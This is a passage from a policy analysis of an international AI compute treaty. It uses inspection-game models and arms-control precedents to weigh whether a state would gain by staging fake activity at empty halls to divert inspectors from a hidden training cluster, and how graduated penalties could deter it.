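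State A would also demand equal treatment. The INF Treaty gave the Soviet Union a permanent inspection post outside a missile plant in Utah in return for the American post at Votkinsk. If State B asks for more access to State A's data centres, it should therefore expect to open more of its own, even though only State A was caught. State B's intelligence services and AI companies might then oppose the inspections its diplomats were demanding.

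A weaker state without a veto would be easier to pressure, especially if it bought its AI chips abroad. A few companies make nearly all advanced chips, and the governments that control their exports could stop deliveries. But those governments would have to act together, and chips the state already owned would keep working. North Korea was poor and isolated in 1993 and still kept inspectors out. A government that can do serious damage to its neighbours may be freer to refuse inspections than a richer one that depends on trade.

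### Consequences agreed in advance

Treaty members could agree in advance on a series of penalties that fall between doing nothing and threatening war. For an AI agreement between the United States and China, Daley suggests stricter inspection or suspending reciprocal market access. A mild first penalty would give State A less reason to leave the treaty.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran shows how a treaty can keep a violator's patron from blocking a penalty. If a party to the deal reported a serious breach, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Russia and China, which could have vetoed new sanctions, therefore had no way to veto the return of the old ones. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later over Russian and Chinese objections.

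The mechanism worked, but it had only one setting. It restored all the UN sanctions at once, and Iran had said in the deal itself that it would treat their return as grounds to stop keeping its own commitments. An AI treaty could use the same voting rule with smaller steps:

1. If State A does not explain a suspicious site within five days, a visit there does not count towards the annual limit of 20.
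2. If the agency finds that somebody staged a site, it gets ten extra inspections anywhere in State A over the next year.
3. If the Council finds that the government ordered the staging or covered it up, the other parties stop selling State A AI chips for six months, unless the Council votes against it.
4. If inspectors find an undeclared cluster, the treaty's heavier penalties apply.

The second step would not require proof of who ordered the staging, so State A could not avoid it by denying responsibility. A rival could try to trigger it by planting evidence, but an honest State A would only face some extra visits. Even if inspectors could prove staging at only one staged site in ten, they would gain on average one inspection for each one that State A had made them waste.

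Suspending chip sales would be harder to sustain. Chip makers would lobby against it, and sellers outside the treaty would offer replacements. Within a few years of being sanctioned, Iraq gave other countries a financial interest in ending the sanctions, so a short, automatic suspension would be easier to sustain than an open-ended one. Limiting it to AI hardware would also spare ordinary people. The suffering of ordinary Iraqis did much to turn opinion against the sanctions on Iraq.

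To avoid the cheater's dilemma, the treaty should state what State A must do to have each penalty lifted, and other governments should honor those terms even if they still dislike State A's rulers. State A could skip the third step if it admits the staging before inspectors prove it. This leniency should not cover a cluster it is still hiding, because State A could otherwise admit that it staged activity at an empty hall just to look honest.

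Most of these penalties would come too late for a treaty meant to stop anyone from building a dangerous model. Daley points out that a system that detects a forbidden run only after somebody has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning". He therefore wants monitoring during training and a rapid challenge process alongside the penalties. He also notes that a country expecting a lasting, decisive lead would have little reason to accept monitoring. If State A's leaders expected such a lead from the model in the hidden cluster, six months without new chips would not deter them. The penalties are more likely to deter a government that expects only a modest advantage from cheating and wants to keep trading with the countries it deceived.

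## Estimating whether staging would pay

Whether six months without new chips would deter State A depends on how likely its leaders think the penalty is and how much they expect to gain from staging. As a simple test, staging is worthwhile if its benefit is greater than the chance of an effective penalty multiplied by the size of that penalty. *Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001) applies the same idea to violations in general. Inspections deter a state if it can expect to gain less by breaking the rules than by keeping them.

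Nobody has measured the probabilities a government would need for this test, so all the ones below are invented. They are useful only for working out which assumptions matter most.

### The basic test

The test has three terms:

- Benefit: what State A gains from staging compared with hiding the cluster and staging nothing, after paying for the halls. It may gain time, or make other governments less willing to approve State B's next request.
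- Chance of an effective penalty: the chance that others expose the staging, times the chance that they then tie it to State A's government, times the chance that they then enforce a penalty. Enforcement here includes identifying a broken rule and agreeing on a finding.
- Size of the penalty: everything State A would lose, measured in the same units as the benefit.

Suppose the staging has a 60% chance of being exposed, a 50% chance of being attributed once exposed, and a 40% chance of drawing an enforced penalty once attributed. The combined chance of an enforced penalty is 12%, so the penalty must be more than about 8.3 times the benefit (1 divided by 0.12) to deter State A.

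Better detection alone would not change the result much. If exposure were certain, the combined chance of a penalty would be 20%, and the penalty would still have to be more than five times the benefit. If exposure stayed at 60% but State B no longer had to prove who ordered the staging, the chance would be 24%, and the penalty would have to be more than about 4.2 times the benefit. This is a good reason to give every state a duty to prevent and investigate staging on its territory.

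Suppose there is a 30% chance that State B exposes the staging and ties it to State A. Suppose also that State B then tightens its own export controls, and State A loses twice the benefit of staging as a result. State A then expects to lose 60% of the benefit before any vote, so a collective penalty only has to be about 3.3 times the benefit to cancel out the rest.

Mathematicians have studied similar choices since the early 1960s using models called inspection games. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes these as models of an inspector and another party that may have an interest in violating a legal obligation. In the simplest arms control version in *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004), a state gains something from an undetected violation and loses something from a detected one. It complies if the chance of detection exceeds the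 gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss.

In Avenhaus's model, with a 12% chance of detection, the loss would have to be about 7.3 times the gain. This is lower than 8.3 because he assumes a violator gains nothing if inspectors detect the violation, whereas State A keeps the time it gained even if others later expose the staging. He also assumes detection always leads to punishment, which Iklé doubted.

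### Limits on the size of the penalty

Treaty drafters may not be able to make up for a low chance of a penalty by making the penalty very large if inspectors adjust to what they expect states to do. Spengler, of the University of York, describes a result by the political scientist George Tsebelis, who showed that higher penalties need not reduce crime in such cases. When inspectors expect fewer offences, they inspect less, which makes offending attractive again.

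The result depends on what inspectors want. In Avenhaus's model of ticket checks on Munich's public transport, doubling the fine halves the best rate of checks but also halves the share of passengers who travel without a ticket, because the transport company collects the fines and so has a reason to keep checking. A treaty agency would earn nothing from a penalty, and member governments might cut its budget if violations seemed rare. Drafters could avoid this by writing a minimum number of inspections into the treaty.

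Another limit is how much State A has to lose. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) models a deal in which one state rewards another for not arming and withdraws the reward if it detects cheating. The reward comes from what the two save by avoiding an arms race or a war. So State A cannot lose more than the treaty is worth to it unless other governments are willing to do something worse than end the treaty. If the treaty is worth only five times what State A expects to gain from staging, ending it cannot impose a penalty of 8.3 times that gain.

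Coe and Vaynman also assume that a state that succeeds in arming will reveal its new strength to bargain with it. Suppose that in a given period half of all secret attempts succeed and monitors detect 30% of attempts. On their assumption, 65% of attempts would become known, because every success would be revealed and monitors would detect 30% of the failures. But State A might prefer to keep its model secret and use it for research or hacking. If every success stayed secret until monitors found it, only 30% of attempts would become known.

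### Staging at several sites

The 60% chance of exposure is the chance that any of State A's staging is exposed. If each site has a 20% chance of exposure, independent of the others, the chance that at least one is exposed is about 59% for four sites. For ten sites it is about 89%, because the chance that all ten stay secret is 0.8^10, or about 11%.

Repeated staging is therefore very likely to be exposed, but it may still benefit State A. Suppose inspectors have time for three visits and choose at random among the hidden cluster and the staged sites. Their chance of reaching the cluster is 30% with nine staged sites and 15% with 19. The chance that others expose at least one staged site rises only from 87% to 99%. If the penalty is the same for one staged site as for 19, State A has little reason to stop at nine, so a treaty should increase the penalty with each staged site.

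In practice, the sites would hardly be independent. If the same contractor fits out ten sites and the only risk is that he talks, State A has an 80% chance of keeping all ten secret and a 20% chance of having them all exposed at once. Sharing a contractor means fewer people know about the staging, but each of them can reveal more.

Shared suppliers help State B more if investigators can expose each site by other means, such as satellite pictures or a guard's testimony. The chance of exposing at least one site is then still 89%, and the contractor's invoices from that site can lead investigators to the other nine. The invoices may also lead them to whoever paid the contractor, which would raise the chance of attribution above 50%.

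Exposing staging at one site also makes State A's other empty halls more suspicious, even if nothing connects them. Suppose State B's estimate of the chance that any one of them was staged rises from 5% to 20%. A clue that would have raised the earlier estimate to 34% would now raise the estimate to about 71%. Council members may also stop holding earlier inspections that found nothing against State B, so State A could lose what it gained by discrediting State B.

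### A training run of 29 days

The If Anyone Builds It website gives each chip's full rate as 990 trillion operations a second (990 TFLOP/s). Training runs are slower than this because chips have to wait for data and for one another. If State A's 1,000 chips average 40% of the full rate, they would reach the MIRI draft treaty's limit of 1e24 FLOP in about 29 days, and the lower limit of 1e23 for further training of an existing model in less than three days.

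State A might not need the full 29 days. As Daley notes, better algorithms get more capability from the same amount of computing, so a run below the limit could eventually achieve what the limit was meant to prevent.

If State B uses the draft's clarification procedure, the first inspection could begin about a week after its complaint. State A would have five days to explain, the Council one day to decide, and inspectors one day to get access. Inspectors might make three visits before the run ends. A finding and a penalty would come much later, judging by the more than four years NATO took to agree that Russia's 9M729 missile violated the INF Treaty.

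Leaders usually care less about a distant loss than about an immediate one. If State A's leaders discount future losses by 5% a year, a penalty four years away has to be about ten times the benefit instead of 8.3 times. At 20% a year, it has to be about 17 times.

A late penalty can still deter leaders who expect to be in power when it arrives, as long as it threatens something they will still want, such as chips for their next model. They must also believe that other governments will still care by then.

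*Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) considers a state that would gain steadily from a violation until inspectors caught it, and would then incur a fixed penalty. The state complies only if the expected time to detection is shorter than the penalty divided by the gain per period. In one example, a thorough inspection after four periods is certain to detect any violation, and inspectors can make one earlier visit, at the end of the first, second or third period.

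If inspectors choose the date of the earlier visit at random, with the right probabilities, they can keep the expected time to detection to about 1.8 periods. To deter a violation, the penalty then has to exceed 1.8 periods of gain. If the earlier visit has a 50% chance of missing a violation, that threshold rises to about 2.7 periods. Staging that diverted half of the earlier visits would raise it by the same amount, making the original violation harder to deter. If earlier visits never miss a violation, the same random schedule is best whatever the state's gains and losses, which is useful because inspectors can only guess at those.

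However, State A would get almost all of its gain on about day 29, rather than steadily, because a half-trained model may be worth little, while a finished one can be copied at once. Inspectors should therefore maximise their chance of reaching the cluster before that day, even if this makes the average time to detection longer. Avenhaus and Krieger analyse such deadlines separately, as "critical time" games.

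### Staging or staying quiet

State A could also hide its cluster without staging anything. Staging may waste State B's inspections, but it may also give State B a reason to study State A more closely. Analysts who check electricity records to explain an empty hall could notice a large load at another, undeclared building.

Suppose State A stages suspicious activity at four sites and inspectors have time for three visits. Without the staging, inspectors who suspected the cluster's site would go straight there. With it, they choose at random among five sites and have a 60% chance of reaching the cluster in time. Suppose also that the extra scrutiny makes State B 20 percentage points more likely to suspect the cluster's site, and that a visit in time stops the training run.

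| Chance that State B would suspect the cluster's site without staging | Chance of discovery in time if State A stays quiet | Chance of discovery in time if State A stages | Penalty needed to deter staging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 24% | None |
| 30% | 30% | 30% | Any |
| 50% | 50% | 42% | About 0.7 times the value of the model |
| 80% | 80% | 60% | About 1.7 times the value of the model |

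The last column uses the 12% chance of a penalty. The model's value is everything State A would lose if inspectors stopped the run. In the third row, staging reduces the risk of discovery by eight percentage points, so its benefit is 8% of the model's value. A penalty of 8.3 times that benefit is only about two-thirds of the model's value, so the multiple may be easier to reach than it sounds.

On these numbers, staging backfires even without any penalty if State B had little idea where the cluster was. Staging is most useful to a government already under suspicion, because extra scrutiny harms it less. But State A may not know what State B suspects, and if it wrongly believes that State B has found the cluster, it may stage activity when staying quiet would have been safer.

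The result would be different if State B had few analysts. The staged sites might then occupy them all without making anyone look harder elsewhere. In the first row, staging without extra scrutiny would reduce the chance of discovery from 20% to 12%. State B can make staging less attractive by keeping some analysts searching for undeclared chips instead of investigating the suspicious halls.

A penalty that deters staging may not deter the hidden cluster, because State A could still run the cluster without staging anything. State B might then be worse off if the staging would have led its analysts to the cluster. The penalty for an undeclared cluster should therefore be much larger than the penalty for staging.

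### When a false alarm helps the accused

Inspection games usually assume that a false alarm hurts both the inspector and the inspected state. *Inspector Leadership* (2009), a chapter on how inspectors can gain by announcing their strategy, calls avoiding false alarms "clearly in both players' interest". Avenhaus also gives both players a loss from each false alarm. A state that stages suspicious activity to cause false alarms gains from them, so results that depend on a shared loss may not apply to it.

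One such result, from Avenhaus, is that an inspector who credibly announces a sensitive enough standard in advance can persuade a state to comply, whereas without this commitment the state would sometimes cheat. A more sensitive standard misses fewer violations but raises more false alarms, so it would make the cluster harder for State A to hide but also give State A more false alarms to exploit.

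Coe and Vaynman assume that monitors may miss cheating but never mistake compliance for cheating. They say a modest rate of false alarms would not change their main results, but a higher rate makes a deal harder to sustain because a state might be punished even when it complies. If staging became common, honest states would be more likely to be punished by mistake and might leave the treaty. State A would then lose too if it wanted the treaty to keep restraining its rivals.

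State B could ask for more access to sort real sites from staged ones, but Coe and Vaynman's main argument is that access also reveals military secrets. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections of Soviet missile sites, then concluded that it could not accept them on its own territory. The two sides later agreed on narrower inspections, including a sensor that could identify a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing the technical details of other missiles. Opening an empty hall risks far fewer secrets than opening a working data centre, so State A can allow inspectors broad access to its staged sites and then refuse access elsewhere on security grounds.

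Uncertainty can benefit both sides. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models a small power that refuses inspections so that a big power cannot tell whether it has advanced weapons. The doubt discourages an attack, so the small power has less reason to acquire the weapons. Under some assumptions about costs and the big power's likely intentions, both do better than they would with full inspection.

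Baliga and Sjöström's model gives little support to baiting. Its small power uses doubt in place of weapons and keeps inspectors out, whereas State A already has its cluster and wants inspectors to visit its halls. Baliga and Sjöström also assume that inspectors never make mistakes, and such inspectors would end the doubt about a hall in one visit.

But their warning about serious mistakes does apply, because a big power that cannot see what the small one has may attack it anyway. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* (Hummel, 2015) considers a country with two possible enemies, one inclined to attack if the country is weak and the other if it is becoming strong. Whether ambiguity makes sense depends on how hawkish the enemies are and how good their intelligence is. Similarly, a staged site that only embarrasses State B could frighten another rival into bombing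 the site.

Even a small risk of attack changes the basic test. If staging carries a 2% chance of an attack that would do State A harm equal to 20 times the benefit, the expected loss from an attack is 40% of the benefit. The treaty's penalty then need only be five times the benefit to deter State A.

### Conditions that favour each view

No single condition in the table below decides the matter, and a strong one can outweigh several others.

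| Condition | Staging is more likely to pay if | Staging is more likely to backfire if |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicion of the real site | State B already suspects it | State B has little idea where it is |
| State B's analysts | The staged sites occupy nearly all of them | Some keep searching for undeclared chips |
| Staged sites | They have no common staff or suppliers, and the penalty does not grow with their number | One exposed site leads to the others, and each adds to the penalty |
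| Treaty duties | State B must prove that the government ordered the staging | State A must prevent and investigate staging by anyone |
| Speed | The training run ends before inspectors reach the cluster | Inspectors can reach it and stop the run within weeks |
| Penalties | They depend on a divided Council | They are automatic, or State B can impose them alone |
| State A's aims | It expects a permanent lead from one model | It wants to keep buying chips and keep its rivals in the treaty |
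| Rivals' reaction to a false alarm | They ask for an inspection | They may use force before anyone has looked inside |
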